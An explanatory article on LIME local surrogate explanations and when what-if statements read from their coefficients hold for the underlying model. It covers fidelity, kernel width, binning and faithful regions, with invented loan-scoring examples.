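# What-if reasoning from local explanations: when a changed input is still covered by the explanation

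## What is a local surrogate explanation?

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complex one near a single input. It is a method from explainable artificial intelligence, the part of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees may have too many parameters for anyone to trace by hand how an input leads to an output. An analyst can instead run the complex model on many variations of one input and fit a readable model, usually a short weighted sum, to the results.

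Suppose a bank uses a model, the *target model* f, to give loan applications a score between 0 and 10 based on the applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and other entries. One applicant, who earns £30,000, receives a score of 5.6 and asks why. Her application is the *explained input*, x0. To explain the score, an analyst fits a simple model, the *surrogate* g, around her application. In the surrogate, each additional £1,000 of income might add 0.1 to the score. She will probably take this to mean that the bank's model would give her a score 0.2 higher if she earned £2,000 more. This is a *what-if statement*, a claim about what the target model would output if stated features of her application were different.

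A local surrogate only has to fit the target model close to the explained case (Gruber and Kopper, *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*). A global surrogate has to imitate the target model everywhere, which a simple model can rarely do. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local surrogate method. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its many variants. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning the analyst only needs to be able to run the target model.

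### The LIME procedure

For data in a table, such as loan applications, the procedure has five steps.

1. The software generates altered inputs, here artificial applications with other incomes, debts and so on. The default number is 5,000, according to the documentation of the LIME package.
2. It runs the target model on each of them and records the scores.
3. It gives each altered input a weight, which shrinks with distance from the explained input.
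4. It fits a linear model with few features to the recorded scores, so that errors on heavily weighted inputs count for more.
5. It displays the coefficients of that linear model, largest first. These are the explanation.

The altered inputs together with their weights form the *sampled neighbourhood*. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_{x_0}) + \Omega(g).$$

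Here G is the family of simple models under consideration, for instance all linear models. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly g imitates f, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The function $\pi_{x_0}$ supplies the weights. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and his co-authors use a weighted squared error and an exponential weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_{x_0}) = \sum_{z} \pi_{x_0}(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_{x_0}(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_0, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

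The sum runs over the altered inputs z. z′ is the same input rewritten in the features shown to the reader, which for a plain table of numbers can be the original columns. D measures distance. The weighting function $\pi_{x_0}$ is the *kernel*, and σ is the *kernel width*. An altered input at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of about 0.02. There is no settled rule for choosing σ.

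The penalty is zero when g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so it acts as a hard cap on the number of features. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the solution. They select K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. By default, the package instead fits the final model with ridge regression, a close relative of least squares.

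*Fidelity* is the agreement between surrogate and target model, and it has meaning only for a stated set or distribution of inputs. The loss above measures it on the sampled neighbourhood. Looser definitions are common. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a different way of building local models, calls for accuracy in the "immediate vicinity" of the input without specifying its size. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged from the start that a target model may be so nonlinear, even close to the explained input, that no linear surrogate is faithful there. They suggested estimating faithfulness on the samples and showing the estimate to the user. The package accordingly returns an R² score, which measures how much of the variation in the target model's outputs the surrogate reproduces.

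### From a coefficient to a what-if statement

A linear surrogate has the form $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$. Changing feature j by $\Delta_j$ changes the surrogate's output by $w_j \Delta_j$, and changes to several features add up. If the applicant's surrogate has a coefficient of 0.1 per £1,000 of income and −0.15 per £1,000 of debt, then £2,000 more income and £2,000 less debt raise its output by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 points. This calculation describes g, and the what-if statement applies the result to f.

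Applying the surrogate's answers to the target model can lead to small mistakes, apart from any question of accuracy. The regression line need not pass through the target model's output, so the surrogate may give the applicant 5.4 where the bank's model gave 5.6. If a change then raises the surrogate's score by 0.2, "the score would rise by 0.2" and "the score would be 5.6" are different claims about the bank's model, which already gave 5.6. If the analyst standardised the columns before the fit, each coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation, which the reader has to convert into pounds. A feature outside the top K has a coefficient of zero in g, so the surrogate implies that changing it has no effect, though doing so may well change the target model's output.

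### Words, image patches and bins

For text and images, LIME alters the input by removing or masking pieces of it. The readable features of a text are its words, each present (1) or absent (0), and the altered inputs are copies with some words missing. In an image, the features are super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour, and the software greys some of them out. The surrogate uses only which pieces remain as input, so the target model may work internally on quite different quantities.

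What-if statements are then about removing words or image patches. Ribeiro's 2016 blog post *LIME* gives an example with a random forest that classifies newsgroup messages as "atheism" or "Christianity". The forest gave one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the e-mail header, had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Without the two words, the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and it was close to that when Ribeiro removed them. The surrogate has no term for replacing one word with another, or for changing an image in any way other than blanking a patch. For example, patches give no useful explanation of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a case from the original paper.

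The coefficients also can't always be read as changes in probability. In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar explains why a spam filter gave a probability of 0.99 to the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the altered comments he prints, the probability drops to 0.17 whenever "channel!" is missing and stays at 0.99 otherwise, so it is reasonable that LIME puts all the weight on that word. But the word's coefficient is 6.18, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Subtracting the coefficient from 0.99 would give −5.19, which can't be a probability.

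Numeric columns in a table raise a less visible problem, because the package does not by default use the numbers as they stand. It cuts each numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data and replaces the value with a yes-or-no feature: is the income in the same bin as the applicant's, or not? The coefficient describes membership of that bin. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what it converges to as the number of samples grows. If the target model is itself linear, with slope $\lambda_j$ on feature j, the coefficient is

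$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1} \sum_{b=1}^{p} \bigl(m_{b^*} - m_b\bigr),$$

where p is the number of bins, $m_b$ is the average sampled value in bin b, and b* is the bin that contains the explained input. The slope is there, but multiplied by the average gap between the applicant's bin and the others.

An invented example shows how much this coefficient can differ from a slope. Suppose the bank's model adds exactly 0.1 points per £1,000 of income at every level, and the average incomes in the four bins are £15,000, £27,000, £39,000 and £66,000. The applicant earns £30,000, which puts her in the second bin (£22,000 to £33,000). The average gap between her bin and the others is (12 − 12 − 39)/3 = −13, in thousands of pounds, so the coefficient is −1.3, even though more income always raises the score. The coefficient correctly shows that people in her bin score lower, on average,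 than people spread evenly over the other three, but it is a very poor guide to how her score would change if her income did.

| Change to the applicant's income | Change in g | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| Up £2,000, same bin | 0 | +0.2 |
| Up £4,000, into the next bin | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Down £15,000, into the lowest bin | +1.3 | −1.5 |

The coefficient can also be nearly zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features 100 times at an input near the middle of every feature's range. The coefficients were well away from zero with four bins per feature, but all dropped to nearly zero with five, because the central bin's average then equals the average of the others. The same analysis implies that any two applicants who fall in the same bin for every feature receive the same explanation, up to sampling noise, however much their scores differ.

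For a nonlinear target model and a wide kernel, the coefficient is the average output with the feature in the applicant's bin, minus the average output with it in any other bin, while all other features vary over their whole range. Users who want a coefficient per pound can switch the binning off. *bLIMEy* (2019), a framework that splits surrogate explainers into interchangeable parts, treats the conversion into readable features as necessary for text and images but optional for tabular data. The £2,000 example assumes a surrogate without bins.

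### Where samples fall, where they count and where the models agree

"Near the explained input" can refer to three different sets of inputs, and much of the confusion about local explanations comes from treating them as the same set.

The software draws its samples from a wider set than the word "local" suggests. With binning on, the package picks a bin for each feature with equal probability, whatever the applicant's own values are, so the artificial applications cover the full range of the training data. With binning off, it draws each numeric feature from a normal distribution around the mean of the training data, unless the user asks for samples centred on the explained input. Molnar calls this problematic, but he also sees a benefit in the wide spread, because it makes it more likely that some samples get a different prediction, and without those the surrogate would have nothing to learn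 from. The package also draws each feature independently of the others, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) gives this as one reason why LIME's explanations can be inconsistent.

Another is the set of inputs that carry appreciable weight. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the samples from binned data as more global than local, with the weighting as a counterbalance. The strength of that counterbalance depends on the kernel width, ν. In the binned version, a sample that differs from the applicant in k bins has weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$. With the documented default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, a sample that shares no bin with the applicant still has about 41 per cent of the full weight.

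Then there is the *faithful region*, the set of inputs at which surrogate and target model differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε:

$$\{\, z : |f(z) - g(z)| < \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A what-if statement depends on the region where the surrogate agrees with f. The shape of f determines this region, and the analyst does not choose it. If the bank's model adds a full point as soon as income passes £31,000, agreement can end £1,000 above the applicant's income, among samples that carry almost full weight. If the model is linear throughout, agreement extends far past the last sample. The region can also have separate pieces, since a straight line may cross a curve again far away.

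A standard LIME explanation does not describe this region. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) remark in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that the scope of a local linear model is "sometimes unspecified", so it is unclear which other inputs the model applies to. They contrast this with explicitly scoped rules, such as a path through a decision tree ("income above £28,000 and no missed payments"), where anyone can check whether a given case falls under the rule. Such a rule may still be wrong about some of the cases it covers, but a reader given only a list of coefficients cannot tell which cases the explanation covers.

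### Counterfactual explanations

A what-if statement from a surrogate resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) advocated in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input and the target model's output for it, ideally with as small a change as possible. In their example, also about a loan, the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have made an offer at £45,000. A surrogate could produce the same statement, but the counterfactual comes from running the target model on the application with £45,000 in it, so there is no approximation error for that input.

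Wachter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a curved score function of one variable and a person who wants a score of −10 or lower. They fit straight lines to the curve over ranges of various sizes around the person's current value. The line for the narrowest range reaches −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Another line reaches −10 near 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. Two more lines are flat at 0, so on them no input gives any other score. The counterfactual is an input of 2.15, where the true score is low enough.

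The example suits counterfactuals because the person in it asks how to reach a particular output. Wachter et al. themselves call the two approaches generally incomparable. Someone who wants to know how the score responds to small changes learns little from a single distant point. The offer at £45,000 does not tell the applicant how much another £1,000 would add to her score, or whether the bank would also lend at £50,000. She can conclude that a smaller change would fail only if the search has established that no nearer input gets an offer.

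## When is a what-if statement read from a surrogate true of the model?

A what-if statement is true of the target model if the surrogate's error is small enough for that kind of claim. "The score would be 5.8", "the score would rise" and "the bank would approve the loan" can all come from the same coefficient, but an error that makes one of them false may leave the others true.

The gap between f and g at an input x is e(x) = |f(x) − g(x)|, and the faithful region is where e(x) < ε. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) uses the same definition and leaves the choice of ε to the user. The right ε depends on the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 is harmless to an applicant 0.3 above the approval threshold but matters a great deal to one 0.02 below it.

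Even the explained input can lie outside the region, although Havasi and colleagues describe local surrogates as very good at the point of interest. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in a census dataset. With LIME's own sampling, the surrogate's output for the explained person differed from the forest's probability by 0.089 on average. In a synthetic test with a neural network, the average gap was about 0.19 at inputs close to the border between the network's two classes. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, examined LIME explanations of a random forest trained on the Iris flower data. In about a fifth of them, the surrogate's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. The conditions below must therefore include the gap at the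 explained input, e(x0).

### Conditions for each kind of claim

Here x is the changed input and t is the threshold for approval.

| Claim read from the surrogate | What holds for the target model |
|---|---|
| "The score would be g(x)" | Correct to within ε exactly when e(x) < ε |
| "The score would change by g(x) − g(x0)" | Off by at most e(x) + e(x0) |
| "The score would be higher" (or lower) | True if the predicted change exceeds e(x) + e(x0) |
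| "The bank would approve" (or refuse) | True if g(x) is on that side of t by more than e(x) |
| "This feature has no effect" | The effect is at most e(x) + e(x0) at each value tried |

By definition, a value read from a surrogate is true of the model when the changed input lies in the faithful region. In Burger's census test, 18 per cent of the values that LIME's surrogates gave for other, similar people were below 0 or above 1. Those values could not be exactly right, though some may have been close.

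For the size of a change, two errors are involved, one at each end:

$$\bigl[f(x)-f(x_0)\bigr]-\bigl[g(x)-g(x_0)\bigr]=\bigl[f(x)-g(x)\bigr]-\bigl[f(x_0)-g(x_0)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is at most e(x) + e(x0) in absolute value, which is below 2ε if both inputs are in the faithful region. The errors can also cancel. The surrogate gave the applicant a score of 5.4, which is 0.2 below the bank's model's score of 5.6. If the surrogate is also 0.2 too low after the change, the predicted rise is exactly right, but if it is 0.2 too high, the predicted rise is off by 0.4. Adding the predicted change to the known score of 5.6 gives an estimate of the new score without any constant offset.

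The direction of a change is certain when the predicted change is larger than the sum of the surrogate's errors at the two inputs. If we know only that both inputs lie in the faithful region, the predicted change has to be at least 2ε. With a coefficient of 0.10 per unit and a tolerance ε of 0.05, the input has to change by at least one full unit. A guarantee about values is therefore least informative about the smallest changes, because two functions can stay within 0.05 of each other while one rises and the other briefly falls.

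"The score would be higher at x" is also a weaker claim than "every step towards x raises the score", which must hold for each pair of values along the way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies the stronger claim, because people who want a better decision need to know whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases around their own case.

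A claim about the decision needs a margin between the surrogate's value and the threshold. If x is in the faithful region and g(x) is at least t + ε, then f(x) is above t. If g(x) is within ε of t, f(x) could be on either side of t. When the margin is wide, the claim can be correct even if the surrogate's value is noticeably off. In an example from White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. With marital status changed to "married", the surrogate's estimate was 0.61 and the network's output was 0.57. Both are above one half, so the surrogate correctly predicted the change of class, although its value was off by 0.04.

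The current decision should come from the target model, since LIME does not ensure that its surrogate puts even the explained input in the right class. White and d'Avila Garcez pointed out in 2020 that when the surrogate gets this class wrong, any claim about what would flip the decision is also false. They also measured errors in the size of the change needed to flip the decision. These errors can be large even when the surrogate's score is close to the model's. If the model's score rises by only 0.02 per £1,000 of income near the threshold, a gap of 0.04 between the two scores shifts the required income by £2,000.

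Changing a feature whose coefficient is zero can still move the target model's output by up to e(x) + e(x0). Within the faithful region, "no effect" therefore means "an effect smaller than 2ε". Because this claim covers a whole range of values, one successful test does not establish it. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark on an X-ray, which should not affect a model's disease prediction. Havasi and colleagues found that their method for computing guaranteed boxes can show that such a claim is false, because the surrogate stops matching the model as the omitted feature changes.

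### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A bank's model scores applications between 0 and 1, and the bank approves those that score at least 0.54. Let u be a change to an applicant's credit card limit, in thousands of pounds, and v a change to the length of her credit history, in years. Around her application the model is

$$f(u,v) = 0.40 + 0.10u - 0.02u^2 + 0.05uv.$$

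Her own application, x0 = (0, 0), scores 0.40, so the bank refuses it. The surrogate g = 0.40 + 0.10u matches the model's value and slopes at x0, and its error elsewhere is |−0.02u² + 0.05uv|. The tolerance ε is 0.05.

| Change | Surrogate g | Model f | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| u = 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.045 |
| u = 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.125 |
| u = 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
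| u = −1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| v = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| u = −1 and v = 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| u = 5 and v = 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

If only the credit limit changes, the gap is 0.02u², which stays below 0.05 until u reaches about 1.58. A limit £1,500 higher (u = 1.5) is therefore inside the faithful region. The surrogate gives 0.55 there, enough for approval, but the model gives 0.505 and the bank would refuse. The surrogate's score is only 0.01 above the threshold of 0.54, and it would have to be 0.05 above to guarantee that the model also approves. The surrogate reaches that score, 0.59, at u = 1.9, where it is no longer faithful. Raising the credit limit alone would never be enough, because the model's score peaks at 0.525.

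The claim that a higher limit would give her a better score than she has now holds up to £5,000, more than three times as far as the faithful region extends. But not every further £1,000 helps. From u = 2.5 on, every increase lowers the model's score, and at u = 5 it is back to its current value, while the surrogate's score has climbed to 0.90.

Changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Lowering the limit by £1,000 produces a gap of 0.02 and adding a year of credit history produces none, but doing both produces a gap of 0.07. The term 0.05uv is zero whenever one of the two features keeps its present value, so tests that change one feature at a time cannot reveal it. Every combination is safe if u and v both stay between −0.84 and 0.84, about half the range that was safe for u alone.

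Because of the same term, whether credit history has an effect depends on the limit. The surrogate has no coefficient for credit history, which matches the model at the present limit, where extra years change nothing. If the limit were £2,000 higher, each extra year would add 0.10.

A changed input's distance from the original is a poor guide to whether the surrogate is right about it. The two error terms cancel wherever v = 0.4u, so the surrogate is exactly right when the limit is £5,000 higher and the history is two years longer, even though this is the largest change in the table.

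### A bound from curvature

Along any straight line from x0, the error in this example grows with the square of the distance. For other smooth models the square of the distance gives an upper limit on the error, provided that the surrogate is the tangent to the model at the explained input, with the same value and the same slopes. Let d = x − x0 be the change, and let φ(t) = f(x0 + td) be the model's output after a fraction t of it. The tangent surrogate gives φ(0) + φ′(0) at x, and by Taylor's theorem the rest of the model's output is

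$$f(x) - g(x) = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\varphi''(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose that the curvature of f, meaning its second derivative in any direction, is never larger than M in absolute value between x0 and x. Then |φ″(t)| is at most M‖d‖². The integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1 is one half, so

$$e(x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,M\,\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2.$$

Halving a change cuts the bound to a quarter. If M holds throughout the neighbourhood, all inputs within a distance of √(2ε/M) are in the faithful region. In the credit example, M is about 0.074 and the distance is about 1.16. This is less than the 1.58 for the credit limit alone because the bound covers the worst combination of changes. A change of £1,000 counts the same as a change of one year, so the distance depends on the units.

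For a model that can only be run on chosen inputs, the bound is seldom usable. Nobody knows M. Comparing the outputs at neighbouring inputs can show that the curvature is at least a certain size somewhere, but no finite number of runs can rule out a sharp bend between the inputs tried. Moreover, the surrogate is usually not a tangent. LIME's regression line can be off at x0 in both its value and its slopes. If w is the vector of its coefficients and ∇f(x0) the vector of the model's true slopes, the bound becomes

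$$e(x) \le e(x_0) + \lVert \nabla f(x_0) - w \rVert\,\lVert x - x_0 \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}M\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2,$$

in which the first term does not shrink at all as the change gets smaller.

Many common models also lack the smoothness that the derivation assumes. For example, a neural network built from rectified linear units consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Its second derivative is zero within each piece and does not exist at the creases, where the slope changes abruptly.

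The problem is worse still for tree ensembles, such as random forests. A decision tree gives the same output for all inputs between two neighbouring cut-off values and then jumps, and an average of many trees does the same in smaller steps. Suppose the earlier model, which adds a full point once income passes £31,000, is flat on either side of that jump. Its tangent at £30,000 then has a slope of zero, and its curvature is zero wherever it exists. The formula does not apply to a function with a jump, so someone who put M = 0 into it would wrongly conclude that the tangent is right at every income, when it is off by a full point at every income above £31,000.

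According to Bilodeau and colleagues, simple local methods such as the gradient are reliable only when the model is linear or the question is about an infinitesimally small change. The second case is of little use to an applicant who wants to know the effect of a £2,000 change.

### Woodward's account of explanation

The idea that an explanation should support what-if statements, and do so over a range of changes, comes from the philosophy of science. An older view held that to explain an event is to derive it from a law. In a well-known counterexample, we derive that Mr Jones will not get pregnant from the true premises that he takes birth control pills and that no man who takes them gets pregnant, yet the pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant. The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argued that the derivation fails as an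 explanation because it wrongly suggests that Mr Jones would get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. On Woodward's account, an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", so it needs a general relationship that correctly describes how the outcome would change if its causes did.

Such a relationship does not have to hold everywhere. Woodward uses the term "domain of invariance" for the changes under which it still holds. He takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, the relationship between the pressure on a car's accelerator and the car's speed. This relationship may be very accurate on a flat, dry road, but it fails on a hill, in a headwind, or if someone stamps on the pedal hard enough to break it. Woodward accepts that the relationship explains the car's speed within its domain, though he considers the explanation shallow.

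Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a case that looks almost exactly like a linear surrogate. A plant's height Y is a weighted sum of water X₁ and fertiliser X₂, plus unknown errors U: Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U. The equation is explanatory if, for some changes to the water and fertiliser, it gives approximately the right change in height. They expect it to hold only over a narrow range. For example, a large quantity of water on the last day of the season would not make the plant much taller.

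They argue that one explanation can be deeper than another by being more accurate over the same range of changes, by holding over a wider range, or by working for both increases and decreases when the other works for only one. It can also be deeper by including a variable that the other assumes is constant. Newton's theory, for example, includes the mass and radius of the planet, which Galileo's law of falling bodies treats as fixed. In the worked example, length of credit history is such a variable. The coefficient of 0.10 for the credit limit is the model's slope at her present length of history. With a history three years shorter, the slope would be 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, and a higher limit would lower her score.

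Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanatory relationship to hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values. Agreement only at scattered points is not enough, and they compare it to a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day. For surrogates, this excludes distant inputs where a straight line happens to cross the model's curve again. The line gives the correct values there, but that is no reason to trust it in between.

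### Surrogates judged by this standard

White and d'Avila Garcez brought Woodward's account to machine learning in both of their papers, mainly to criticize counterfactual explanations. In their example, Mr Jones is refused a loan on an income of $32,000 and learns that he would have succeeded with $35,000. He does not learn whether his income has no effect on the prediction until it reaches $35,000, or whether $34,000 and an MBA would have been enough. To know that, he needs an equation that relates the features to the prediction, even if it is true only in a limited domain. They designed CLEAR to supply both the equation and tested counterfactuals. It forces the regression through the explained input, so that e(x0) is zero, and fits the equation on inputs that extend from the explained case to just beyond the border between the classes, because the what-if questions are about that range.

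Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, turned Woodward's definition into a formula. An explanation of a model's output is a rule that matches the model to within ε at the explained input and at one or more other inputs with a different output. The rule is about the model, so it can be correct even if the model is wrong about the world. Buijsman acknowledges that this is a very weak requirement. Read literally, it even allows a rule that gives 0.40 for every application in the worked example, because the model's score at u = 0.1 is 0.4098, which differs from 0.40 but is well within the tolerance. Requiring the two outputs to differ by at least 2ε would exclude such a rule, for the same reason that a claim about direction needs a margin of that size. The formula also has no counterpart to Hitchcock and Woodward's neighbourhood, so a rule can qualify by matching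 the model at just two isolated points.

An explanation has to be helpful as well as accurate and wide in range. The model itself would be the best explanation on range and accuracy alone, but Buijsman argues that a complete list of inputs and outputs is not very helpful, and that good explanations also use more abstract variables, such as "mostly yellow" instead of individual pixel colours. White and d'Avila Garcez allow squares and products of features in CLEAR's equations, which would make the surrogate in the credit example exact. They concede that such equations may be too complex for a bank's customers, who may only want to know which features mattered most. A shorter explanation may therefore be valid for fewer changes, which is a reasonable trade-off if the reader knows about it.

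### When an explanation omits its range

On Woodward's account, a narrow or unrecorded range does not disqualify a surrogate, but the reader of the explanation has to know whether the relationship holds for the changes in question. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe simplified models as a "do it yourself kit" with which trained professionals can answer what-if questions without outside help. A linear surrogate gives an answer for every input, however far away, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether the answer at u = 1 or the one at u = 5 is within the range where the relationship holds.

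Rules with an explicit scope at least make clear which inputs they cover. Buijsman's example is LORE, which explains a decision with a rule and a set of counterfactual rules. For a refused loan, LORE might give a rule that covers an income of 800 and a counterfactual rule that the loan would be granted above 900. Someone with an income of 850 can see that neither rule applies, whereas a list of coefficients would give them a definite number even if it was wrong.

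People can often use a scientific law without a stated range because they have other knowledge of where it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring that obeys Hooke's law (force is proportional to extension) until it is stretched too far and breaks. Most people who handle springs have some idea of when that will happen. A loan applicant has no comparable experience of the bank's model, and the analyst who made the explanation may not either.

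*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of statistical and machine-learning models that adapt to context, recommends that local surrogates come with a description of the region in which they are valid. For the credit example, it would be enough to say that if the credit history is unchanged and the limit moves by at most £1,580 in either direction, the score changes by 0.10 per £1,000, to within 0.05. From that tolerance, the applicant could work out that the surrogate's score of 0.55 is too close to the threshold to guarantee approval. However, the £1,580 figure came from knowing the formula for f, which an analyst with a real model does not have.

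## Does the sampled neighbourhood show where the explanation is faithful?

An analyst who does not know the formula for f still knows which altered inputs the software generated and how much weight each one had. This sampled neighbourhood does not show where the explanation is faithful, because the software computes the weights from distances alone. The weights are the same for a linear model as for one whose output jumps at an income £1,000 above the applicant's.

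### Weights without an edge

For numeric features without bins, the LIME package measures distance in standard deviations of each feature. A sample at distance d from the explained input has the weight

$$\pi(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where the kernel width ν is by default 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, suppose that this default simply worked best in the developers' own experiments.

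| Distance from the explained input | Weight with 4 features (ν = 1.5) | Weight with 16 features (ν = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.61 |

The weight falls smoothly with distance and never reaches zero, so the neighbourhood has no boundary. A cutoff at a weight of one half, for example, would be arbitrary, because nothing about the target model changes there. The default kernel width also grows with the number of columns, so the same change to an applicant gets more weight in a model with more features. A rise in income of three standard deviations has a weight of 0.14 in a model with four features and 0.61 in a model with sixteen.

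Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) write in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default kernel width "cannot be regarded as truly local", because it exceeds one standard deviation when there are two or more features. The R version of LIME uses a larger default, the square root of the number of features, according to Kopper in *LIME and Neighborhood*. An analyst who switches from Python to R therefore gets a neighbourhood a third wider by default.

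### The width changes the answer

Take the function f(u) = u³ at the input u = 0, where its true slope is 0. An analyst draws samples from a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation σ and fits a straight line by least squares. With many samples, the slope of the line approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u \cdot u^3]}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{\sigma^2} = 3\sigma^2.$$

This number follows from a result in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022). For Gaussian samples, the least-squares slope equals the average of the model's own slopes over the samples. The slope of u³ is 3u², which is zero at the explained input and positive everywhere else, so a wider spread of samples produces a steeper line.

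With a tolerance ε of 0.1, the faithful region changes as follows.

| Spread σ | Slope of the line | Faithful region around 0 | Share of samples in the faithful region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.49 to 0.49 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 3% |

For the two wider spreads, the shares include narrow bands further out, where the line crosses the curve again. With σ = 0.1, the line is faithful up to almost five standard deviations from the centre, far beyond nearly all the samples. With σ = 1, it is wrong by more than 0.1 for 97 per cent of the samples. R², the score the LIME package returns, is 0.6 in all three cases, because the line's squared errors and the variance of u³ grow in the same proportion as the samples spread out.

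LIME's weights have the same effect as changing the spread of the samples. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1 around the explained input, weighting them with width ν is the same as drawing them with a variance of 1/(1 + 1/ν²). When u is the only feature, the default width is 0.75, so the variance is 0.36 and the slope is 1.08 (ignoring the small ridge penalty). If the table also has three columns that the model does not use, the default width becomes 1.5 and the slope for u rises to 2.08, even though the model's response to u is the same.

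Changing the width can even reverse a what-if statement. Kopper trained a random forest on a wave-shaped relationship and explained the forest's prediction at an input where the curve falls. A width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which fits the curve there, while a width of 2 gave an average slope of +0.64. A reader of the second explanation would expect a small increase in the feature to raise the output, but the increase would lower the output sharply.

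In another of Kopper's simulations, the slope for one feature was 5 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the right slope for the explained input. Larger widths mixed the two slopes, and smaller ones gave coefficients that varied greatly from run to run. The range of good widths shrank when the slope changed more often. For a globally linear model, any width that was not too small worked. How carefully the analyst must choose the width therefore depends on the shape of the target model near the explained input. Analysts usually want an explanation because they don't know that shape.

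Kopper could tell good widths from bad ones because the data were simulated and the true slopes were known. *Regional Explanations* reports that slight changes in the width could considerably alter LIME's coefficients on a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features, where there was no true local importance to compare them with.

### What the LIME variants found

LIME's explanations can describe the target model as a whole more than its behaviour near the explained input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, using a random forest on two interlocking half-moons, where the border between the classes bends. They picked three inputs near parts of the border that run in different directions, but LIME's surrogates put the border at a similar angle for all three. Features that matter across the whole dataset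 had obscured those that matter only in one area. The surrogates also matched the forest less closely within a small radius of the explained input than within a large one.

A narrower kernel helped little. When Laugel and colleagues tuned the kernel width for each dataset, average local fidelity rose only from 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on a tennis dataset. Their own method, which finds the nearest point where the prediction changes and draws samples around it, scored 0.85 on the credit data and 0.98 on the tennis data. It works better for questions about what would flip a decision, but it moves the centre of the neighbourhood away from the explained input, and a model that outputs a number has no decision border to search for.

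In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) described the choice of kernel width as a trade-off between stability (repeated runs give similar coefficients) and adherence (the linear explanation fits the model well, as measured by R²). In their one-dimensional test, a wider kernel made LIME's explanations more stable but less adherent. The user sets a minimum R², and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that reaches it.

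They applied it to a model of the risk of death, with a target R² of 0.9, and read the coefficients as what-if statements. Going from age 65 to 66 would raise one person's predicted risk by 3.56 points, while going from 49 to 50 would raise another's by only 0.79. But an R² of 0.9 measures the fit across all the weighted samples, so it does not establish the effect of a single year, especially for a model built from boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps.

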